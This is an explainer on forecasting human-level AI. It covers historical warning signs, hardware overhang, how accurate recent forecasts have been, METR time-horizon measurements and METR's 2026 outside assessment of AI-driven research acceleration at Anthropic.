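The physicist Ernest Rutherford said in 1933 that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking moonshine. Yudkowsky describes this as a remark about fission, but nobody discovered fission until December 1938. Rutherford was talking about hitting atoms with a beam of particles, and he was right that this takes more energy than it yields. The physicist Leo Szilard read a report of the speech and within weeks had thought of a nuclear chain reaction.

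Enrico Fermi also had doubts, according to Szilard. Early in 1939 Fermi called a chain reaction in uranium a remote possibility, and when a colleague asked how remote, he answered 10%. That fits Yudkowsky's claim that Fermi was 90% confident it was impossible, although Fermi's reactor first ran in December 1942, nearly four years later rather than the three Yudkowsky gives. Yudkowsky says he has lost his source for a second remark, in which Fermi supposedly put nuclear power fifty years away, so that remark is better left out.

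Fermi had heard about fission only weeks before he gave his estimate, and the evidence changed fast. By April 1939 a team in Paris had published measurements suggesting that each fission releases several neutrons, enough in principle to sustain a chain reaction. In August Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt about bombs. From 1940, American physicists held back their papers on fission, so public signs became scarcer as the breakthrough came closer. The Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed the lack of fission papers in the journals, and in 1942 he wrote to Stalin about it.

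In both cases, experts who lacked one key piece were badly wrong about the date, and once someone had the piece, people close to the work had between one and four years' notice. Yudkowsky chose famous cases in which the forecasts were too late. Forecasts that come too early are no less typical. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon, for example, predicted in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. Confident dates can therefore be wrong in either direction.

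Yudkowsky's prediction that no milestone would work as an alarm has held up so far. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* lists some that people have proposed, including chess, Go, the Turing test and driving cars. AI has reached them without any general agreement that human-level AI was close. Yudkowsky was less accurate in predicting that people would be too embarrassed to say human-level AI was as little as ten years away until the signs were blatant. Many researchers and company heads now say so openly, while others disagree. People also sometimes act before the evidence is settled. In 1987 governments agreed to cut the chemicals that damage the ozone layer while scientists were still arguing about the hole over Antarctica.

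### When the software comes last

Shulman and Sandberg argued in 2010 that how suddenly AI's effects arrive depends on whether hardware or software is the last obstacle. Suppose that in year 0 a project can just afford the hardware to run one human-level AI, and that the computing power it can buy for the same money doubles every two years. If the software is ready in year 0, the project runs one AI that year, two in year 2 and 32 in year 10. If the software takes until year 20, the project can run 1,024 copies on the first day, or fewer copies at higher speed.

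In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg concludes that someone optimistic about software should expect an early and fairly gradual takeoff, because hardware growth limits the number of AIs, while a pessimist should expect a late and very sharp one. Sandberg finds it hard to argue coherently for a takeoff that is both late and smooth.

The late case also gives the least warning. Once hardware is no longer the obstacle, hardware trends can't help predict the date, and progress that depends on rare inventions is irregular. Sandberg worried that after years of disappointment most societies would be unprepared, and that the first project to succeed would be tempted to compromise on safety to keep its lead. He considered preparing institutions in advance or even slowing the improvement of chips, but doubted that anyone would do much about a danger that seemed unlikely. Another option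 was to speed up work on simulating human brains, so that the first human-level machines would arrive while hardware was still scarce. But if neuroscience turned out to be the obstacle, the same hardware overhang would build up.

Sandberg's evidence that software was limiting AI progress is weaker now. He pointed out that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970, and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical improvement in AI. In the following years, developers got much better systems by using much larger training runs, so what looked like a shortage of ideas was partly a shortage of computing power.

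The early case is also weaker than it looks, because machines that can carry out the search can also run many copies of the result. If running the AI takes as much compute as Cotra's central guess, a company that trained the first human-level AI in 90 days with 10^27 FLOP could run about 13,000 copies on the same machines as soon as training ended.

The effects of a breakthrough could be sudden even if progress towards it was gradual and everyone had watched it. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this point about AI systems that improve their own software, a process that could accelerate without any single jump in ability. A shortage of computing power for experiments might hold it back, but Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* finds a good chance that it would not do so until the late stages.

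Plentiful hardware can also shorten the warning time between a new idea and its full effect. The transformer took years to show its full advantage, because developers first had to build up to bigger training runs. A company that found an equally good idea today could try it at full scale within months.

### Choosing a canary

In *Artificial Canaries* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Jess Whittlestone proposed a way to find warning signs, which they called canaries after the birds that miners took underground to detect bad air. They first choose the event they want warning of, such as human-level AI, and ask experts from several fields which abilities or discoveries would have to come before it. The experts draw these milestones as a diagram, with an arrow from each one to those it would make possible. The best canaries are milestones with many arrows leading out, because achieving one would bring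 several others within reach.

Suppose the experts name four missing abilities: remembering what happened months ago, learning a job by doing it, running a long project and choosing good research questions. If they think the other three all depend on lasting memory, then progress on memory is the early warning sign. A system that chose good research questions would be more impressive, but it would come later and give less warning.

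The method forces experts to state what they think is missing, which most forecasts do not, but the diagram is only as good as their understanding of the route. Yudkowsky would reply that anyone who knew all the missing pieces and how they fit together would be most of the way to building the system. Milestones can also mislead, because a program can reach one by a method that doesn't help with anything else, as Deep Blue did.

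The value of any milestone as a warning can be written as

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing it if AI is near / chance of seeing it if AI is far)

Someone who gives human-level AI a 10% chance of arriving within five years has odds of 1 to 9. Seeing a milestone that is three times as likely if AI is that close as if it isn't raises the odds to 3 to 9, or 25%. Even an impressive milestone leaves the odds unchanged if it is equally likely in both cases.

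METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, shows how some forecasters would respond to particular results. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, how likely AI progress was to speed up threefold before 2029. The specialists' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. If AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters would raise their forecast to 18%, which implies that they consider this result about two and a half times as likely if the acceleration is coming as if it isn't. The specialists would raise theirs only to 20.5%. Neither group would change its forecast much after superhuman scores on RE-Bench, a set of day-long research tasks, because many of them expected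 those scores by 2027 anyway.

Eighteen people are too few to establish the value of a milestone, and their answers are only opinions about evidence. But the study did find a result that would bring two disagreeing groups close together, and they named it in advance. Yudkowsky had complained that nobody had both described a fire alarm and argued for how much time it would leave.

### How often do technologies jump?

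In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), AI Impacts looked for sudden leaps in about 40 historical trends. It measured each leap by the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. If the record for a type of structure had been rising by a metre a year and a new one beat it by 100 metres, that counted as a jump of 100 years.

Researchers found ten events that each clearly added more than a century's progress at once. They included the first nuclear weapons, which released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as earlier explosives; the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic; a new superconductor in 1987; and the *Great Eastern*, a steamship of 1858 far larger than any before it. Jumps this large are rare, especially given that the researchers sought out trends in which people suspected one, but not so rare that a forecaster can ignore them.

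But a jump in a trend need not be a surprise. Workers spent several years building the *Great Eastern* beside the Thames, where anyone in London could see it. The atomic bomb shocked most of the world, even though physicists had discussed chain reactions in print in 1939. Asking what people were building would have helped forecasters in both cases, but extending the old trend would not have. Whether a technology counts as a jump also depends on the measure. According to AI Impacts, nuclear weapons were a huge leap in energy per kilogram but not clearly in energy per dollar, at least at first.

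For AI, this means the size of a planned training run may be a better warning than the last few years of test scores. A company needs time to buy chips, build a data centre and connect it to power, and outsiders can see much of that, although they cannot see a new algorithm.

### What scaling makes visible

People who expect human-level AI to come from larger training runs and steadily better methods have the best reason to expect warning. If they are right, each new system will be only somewhat better than the last, and testers can plot the results. Forecasters may then have to predict when the curve will cross a level that matters, because there may be no single breakthrough to put a date on.

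Smooth improvement in AI can produce abrupt results. Suppose a project has 100 steps and fails if any of them goes wrong. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the project 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. A customer who sees only finished projects would see AI go from useless to reliable in a short period, but someone who measures single steps could have predicted the change.

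Test scores mislead people in a similar way. If each equal step of progress doubles a score, one that has just gone from 2% to 4% will reach 32% after three more steps. It is natural to expect another two points each time, which would give only 10%. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives this as one reason his own forecasts were too low.

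### How forecasters did

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear war. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. Four were about AI scores, three on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and one on the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Across these four questions, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to what happened, and the superforecasters 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had considered 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

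Four questions about related abilities are a small sample, and superforecasters don't underestimate progress in every field. They overestimated it in green technology, where they expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. On the four questions, they seem to have applied a general suspicion of fast change to a field where it was happening.

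Later forecasters who followed AI closely did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored the forecasts of 421 people surveyed around the start of 2025. Most had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts for the end of the year were close on four of five tests. They expected 40% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard maths problems, and the best score was 40.7%. They were too high on a programming test and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. Their biggest error was on revenue. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion.

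Todd's title is therefore too sweeping for 2025 but fits 2026 better. He joined the Forecasting Research Institute's regular panel of experts and superforecasters in August 2025. He predicted 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026, but AI reached 94% by September. He predicted 23% on a test of competitive programming, well above the panel's average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. He did better on METR's time horizon for programming tasks. Most forecasters expected a time horizon of three hours at an 80% success rate by the end of 2026, and a system reached that in April. Todd had predicted six hours, which still looked about right in October.

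The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although checking the proof could take years. He had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the proof holds, the researchers were wrong by 28 years about an event less than two years away, an error similar to Wilbur Wright's about flight.

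In *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes a forecasting mistake she noticed within weeks. In January 2026 the best system had a time horizon of about five hours at a 50% success rate, and the long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She forecast 24 hours because progress might have sped up, with 20th and 80th percentiles of 15 and 40 hours. In February METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for the next system, with a range from 5 to 66. She then guessed that the time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

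She and Todd give nearly the same reason. Progress had been faster since 2024, but they could not tell whether that would last, so they picked a rate between the old and the new. This was sensible given what they knew, but it leads careful forecasters to underestimate progress whenever a trend accelerates.

Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too early rather than too late. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within about six months, which was far too early for the industry as a whole. Todd's rule of thumb is that what the leaders expected in six months took six to 18 months. The leaders know about unreleased systems, which should help their forecasts if Yudkowsky's argument is right, but they also have products to sell. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, was written by people with no such products. Their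 *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as the scenario described.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts in the 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% likely | It happened |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% likely | It happened |
| 421 survey respondents | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
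| 421 survey respondents | Cybersecurity test, end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
| More than 1,000 AI researchers | Famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 | Apparently September 2026 |
| Todd | FrontierMath, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September |
| Cotra | Time horizon at 50% success, end of 2026 | 24 hours | About 12 hours by February |
| Company leaders | Various advances | Six months | Six to 18 months |

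Not every forecast about AI should move earlier. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* scored a 2016 survey in which researchers predicted dates for particular milestones, and found six of the dates too early and six too late. Open Philanthropy (2023) mentions an analysis of 64 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that found weak and inconclusive evidence of a bias towards faster progress. The recent errors are mostly about tests, mathematics and revenue. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

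### From test scores to a date

Forecasting next year's scores is a different skill from predicting when human-level AI will arrive. In Epoch AI's survey, people who expected machines to beat humans at every task by 2030 were no more accurate about 2025 than people who expected it later. They could agree on how fast the scores would rise and still disagree about how much progress toward human-level AI the scores represented. The Forecasting Research Institute similarly found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on resolved questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

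Individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament were no more accurate than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not occur. If a breakthrough comes in year 20, someone who says every January that it won't come that year will be right 19 times in a row and then wrong. A good record on such questions therefore doesn't show whether a forecaster can recognise when a breakthrough is near.

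How far ahead forecasters must look is also a problem. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted them 60 days ahead. Nobody has shown that this advantage extends to new inventions decades away.

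AI systems may soon supply most forecasts of this kind. One beat every human entrant to win the seasonal Metaculus Cup in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers it an open question how far AI forecasters' skill carries over to unusual questions. They learn partly by practising on past events with known outcomes, which do not include the arrival of human-level AI.

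Trends can still rule out some dates if the abilities AI lacks are far enough above the measured ones. For years this was the best argument that nothing dramatic would happen soon. In February 2026 Cotra wrote that, for the first time, she saw no solid trend that could rule out AI research being fully automated within the year. She still gave it only a 10% chance, because research also takes judgement and creativity, and AI seemed weaker than people at both. METR was also running out of hard tests. It had only 19 programming tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and the newest system had already solved 14 of them at least once.

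## What do current measurements say about how near it is?

By the autumn of 2026, METR and others were testing how hard a task AI systems can manage. AI companies were also tracking how much AI helps with their own research, and in November METR published an outside check on Anthropic. METR's tests and this check suggest fast progress, but records of everyday work at OpenAI and Google suggest that AI is much less capable than its test scores imply.

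### How METR measures a time horizon

METR times skilled people on tasks, mostly in programming, and then has AI systems attempt the same tasks. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the original study combined three sets of tasks so that METR could compare systems as different as GPT-2 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The easiest set had 66 tasks that take a software developer 1 to 30 seconds. Another was RE-Bench, the set of day-long research tasks.

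Systems usually do worse on tasks that take people longer. METR fits a curve to this decline, which has roughly the form

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^k)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The horizon measures task difficulty by how long a person would take, and the AI may need only a few minutes.

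Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes but an 80% time horizon of only 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These figures make k about 0.58, which gives the system a 43% chance of completing an eight-hour task. For a 99% chance, the task would have to take a person about seven seconds. That estimate extrapolates the curve too far to be reliable, but it shows how much a time horizon depends on the success rate chosen.

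### Why the longest time horizons are unreliable

METR's original study found that the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. In January 2026 METR added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. Its author expects growth to slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding success, takes up a sizeable share of AI companies' compute spending. Until then, companies can quickly expand reinforcement learning by moving compute from other uses.

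METR's time-horizon estimate reached about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In May, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gave an estimate of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR gave only a lower limit because it considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

To see why, suppose a system has the same k as Opus 4.5 and METR gives it ten tasks that each take a person 16 hours. If the system completes five of them, its time horizon is 16 hours. If it completes six, its time horizon is 32 hours, so one lucky attempt doubles the estimate. METR fits the curve to all its tasks at once, which reduces the effect. But when a system completes nearly all the shorter tasks, METR learns little from them about the system's limit.

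Some forecasters work around the shortage of long tasks by converting other test scores into time horizons. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many tests into one score, much as Ho, Denain and colleagues did. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* converts the rise in ECI from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon. Starting from 12 hours, that gives

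12 × 2^2.86 = 87 hours

or more than two working weeks. The conversion assumes that a relation found on shorter tasks still holds at that length, and METR does not have enough long tasks to test this.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

Even an accurate time horizon would not show whether AI had begun to speed up its own development. METR investigated this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. METR used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about 15 interviews and saw scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, and spending on AI assistants. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models and had the right to remove any non-public information before publication.

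The evidence that METR could publish centres on the AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

METR combined this with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. That wider range reflects METR's overall uncertainty, while the confidence interval covers only the estimate from the index.

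A change of this size can move a forecast by several years. Suppose that in October 2025 a forecaster expected some ability to take ten more years at the old pace. At 1.9 times that pace, the ability would arrive around the start of 2031. At 1.3 times, it would arrive in mid-2033, and at three times, in early 2029. These dates assume that the new pace holds steady and that progress on the index counts fully towards the ability.

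The estimate depends partly on models that the public cannot use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, between July and October. Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 with its Haiku 5.5 model, and METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter on AI, thinks someone looking only at released models could conclude that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate. The internal models make that conclusion less likely, though Mowshowitz thinks they rule it out. A few models from one summer and autumn cannot show that the faster rate will last.

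### Faster software or more hardware?

Before METR's assessment, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that it was too early to tell, partly because Mythos might reflect an unusually large rise in training compute. METR saw the internal figures and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration.

Growth in Anthropic's training compute may still have been raising the scores, but if compute grew no faster than before, it cannot explain why the scores began to rise faster. Suppose that growth in compute used to supply half of each year's gain in the index and still supplies the same amount. If the total gain is now 1.9 times as large, everything else has to supply 1.4 times the old total gain instead of 0.5 times, which is 2.8 times as much as before. If compute used to supply two thirds of the gain, everything else has to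 supply 3.7 times as much as before.

In the falling-requirement model, C(t), the compute available to a project for a search, has stayed roughly on its earlier trend, while R(t), the compute the search requires, has begun to fall faster. A forecaster who extrapolated only training compute would have missed this change. METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on increasing compute.

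Hardware may have contributed in other ways, because researchers need chips to run their experiments and AI assistants. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think much of the faster progress probably came from faster growth in inputs such as spending, though they do not determine how much AI contributed. Their result is compatible with METR's finding if the extra money went on staff, data, experiments or AI assistants. A shortage of chips could then slow software improvement even if Anthropic had enough for its training runs.

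METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data or compute would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it is not confident in this conclusion, because its understanding of these limits changed several times as it received more information. Outsiders cannot judge the conclusion because Anthropic removed the analysis of these limits from the public version.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI?

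METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. It calls this figure very uncertain and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

If the guess is right, AI has not yet doubled Anthropic's speed. The pace has risen by 0.9 times the old rate, and AI's 80% share of that increase is about 0.7. Without the additional help from AI, Anthropic would be improving its models at about 1.2 times the old rate, so that help makes its progress about 1.6 times as fast. The calculation leaves out any help AI was already giving before October 2025.

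Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, although METR saw signs that AI would soon contribute more on its own. In informal polls, users of the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, they had reported about half that gain from Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because respondents put little effort into them and because one person's productivity is not the company's rate of progress. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey in an earlier risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size and wording, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. In a 2025 METR experiment, experienced programmers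 believed AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

Even if the answers were accurate, a twelvefold gain for individuals could produce only a twofold gain for the company, because researchers still have to wait for experiments. That would happen if AI sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged.

### What outsiders can check

The AECI mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check. These are also the easiest tasks to train AI on, so scores may rise faster than AI's ability to do vaguer work. For this reason, METR limits its main conclusion to well-specified tasks.

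The earlier period may also be a poor baseline. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and Naam thinks much of the publicly visible acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals. When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other choices of method gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9.

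Bot Mutiny reports that METR considered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests. If rivals' scores are inflated, 1.4 may understate real progress. But the figure for all developers may be more relevant than Anthropic's for forecasting when anyone will build human-level AI, because a company that is catching up does not advance the frontier until it takes the lead.

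METR could also have underestimated the acceleration. Some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data, and AI may soon take over more of the research. The index has sometimes grown more slowly than AI's real-world effects.

Outsiders can't settle these questions because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could disclose that its conclusions depended on this evidence but could not publish it. It concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal, and that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations.

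Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the redactions in a post that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster too, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. He accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, and said many of METR's conclusions match his own.

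The public version of Anthropic's August risk report was more reassuring than the private one. It described a large speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

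The difference is small, but it affects whether Anthropic has reached the thresholds at which its own rules call for more caution. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Based on her reading of the assessment and Anthropic's safety policy, Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks the company has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". McCandlish promised a report "in the coming weeks" with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and where it stands against the policy.

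### Nine minutes at Google

Naam thinks that time horizons and similar forecasts greatly exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He cites figures from OpenAI and Google on how often their systems succeed at tasks of different lengths inside the companies. OpenAI released monthly figures for January to July in September, and a longer and more detailed series in November. Google released a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model.

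Naam finds that, at an 80% success rate, the systems could handle tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is the result after he raised it to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks and for faults in the AI's tools. Time horizons derived from the ECI are about six hours for Google, 41 times Naam's figure, and about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times his figure. The original *AI 2027* scenario was too high by a factor of more than 100.

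Part of the gap arises because METR times skilled programmers, and an expert in the particular field can be up to ten times as fast. A six-hour task on METR's scale might take such an expert little more than half an hour. A further factor of three or four remains. Naam attributes it to METR's need for tasks that a computer can score automatically, which excludes much of the messiness of real work.

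Failures unrelated to task length could also have a large effect. If 15% of real tasks failed because the instructions were unclear or a tool broke, the 80% time horizon on the curve for Opus 4.5 would fall from 27 minutes to less than three, while the 50% time horizon would fall by less than half. Naam's adjustment for OpenAI addresses this problem, and he reports that other assumptions do not change his overall conclusions much. But comparing 80% time horizons requires a good estimate of how common such failures are.

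The gap would matter less if both time horizons grew at the same rate. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take 20 months at four months each. But Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. Going from 16 minutes to a 40-hour working week requires just over seven doublings. That would take about two and a half years at four months per doubling, or more than seven years at one year per doubling.

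Four months of data is too little to establish the slower rate. Researchers also choose which tasks to give the AI, and they probably give it harder ones as it improves. Half-hour tasks in October would then be harder than those in June, so the AI's success rate on them could stay the same while its ability rises. Repeating a fixed set of real tasks each month would give better evidence.

Naam's figures and METR's assessment can both be right. An assistant that fails one in five short tasks can still save time if people catch and fix its failures, and METR found that most of the speed-up came from assistance. But AI that does research without people has to catch its own failures. The OpenAI and Google figures are therefore evidence mainly against forecasts that infer from a long time horizon on METR's tasks that AI can soon replace researchers.

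### What forecasters expected by November 2026

The leaders of the AI Futures Project now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nothing slows development. They define this as a system that can do the job of the best human AI researcher, but faster and cheaply enough to run many copies. Their late 2025 model gave a median of late 2030 for an easier milestone, replacing a company's whole coding staff. Paul Christiano also expects very rapid progress soon.

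METR's assessment made many people expect faster progress. According to Mowshowitz, the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz changed his own view only slightly, because the companies had been describing something similar for months. He thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its own successors without people, less than a year away, but he allows that the estimates may be wrong or that some limit may intervene.

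Todd extrapolated from a different measurement. Anthropic reported in September that Claude, supervised by people, "led" 26% of the company's AI research in August, up from under 1% in February. By this extrapolation, Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year.

The date depends heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line through 1% in February and 26% in August reaches 100% in about February 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points rises fastest in the middle, so it reaches 90% about a year earlier. The measurement is also less independent than METR's, because Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

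The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait, but for a more demanding milestone. In April and May 2026, the institute surveyed the panel about AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI exists before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, experts gave a median year of 2050 and superforecasters gave 2047.

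| Forecaster | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures leaders | AI that surpasses the best human AI researcher and is cheap enough to run many copies | 2027, if nothing slows development |
| Todd's extrapolation | Claude does nearly all of Anthropic's AI research | End of 2027 |
| OpenAI's target | An AI researcher that can advance deep learning and alignment | March 2028 |
| Kwa | AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks | 2032 |
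| Superforecasters on the institute's panel | AI that outperforms 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts on the institute's panel | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |

The panel's forecast sounds earlier than it is because the 2050 date assumes arrival before 2100. The panel put the chance of that at 80%, so the chance of arrival by 2050 is only about 40%. This is approximate because the 80% and the 2050 date are medians of separate answers. The survey was also done months before METR's assessment, and the institute has since said that recent test results suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

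The forecasts' different milestones could explain much of the gap between 2027 and 2050. AI researchers work mostly on computers and can often test an idea within hours or days, so AI can get plenty of practice at their job. A lawyer or a manager may wait months to learn whether a decision was right. But if the AI Futures leaders are right about 2027, companies would soon have huge numbers of superhuman AI researchers to work on what AI still cannot do. For the panel's median to be right too, these researchers would have to spend more than twenty years on the remaining occupations.
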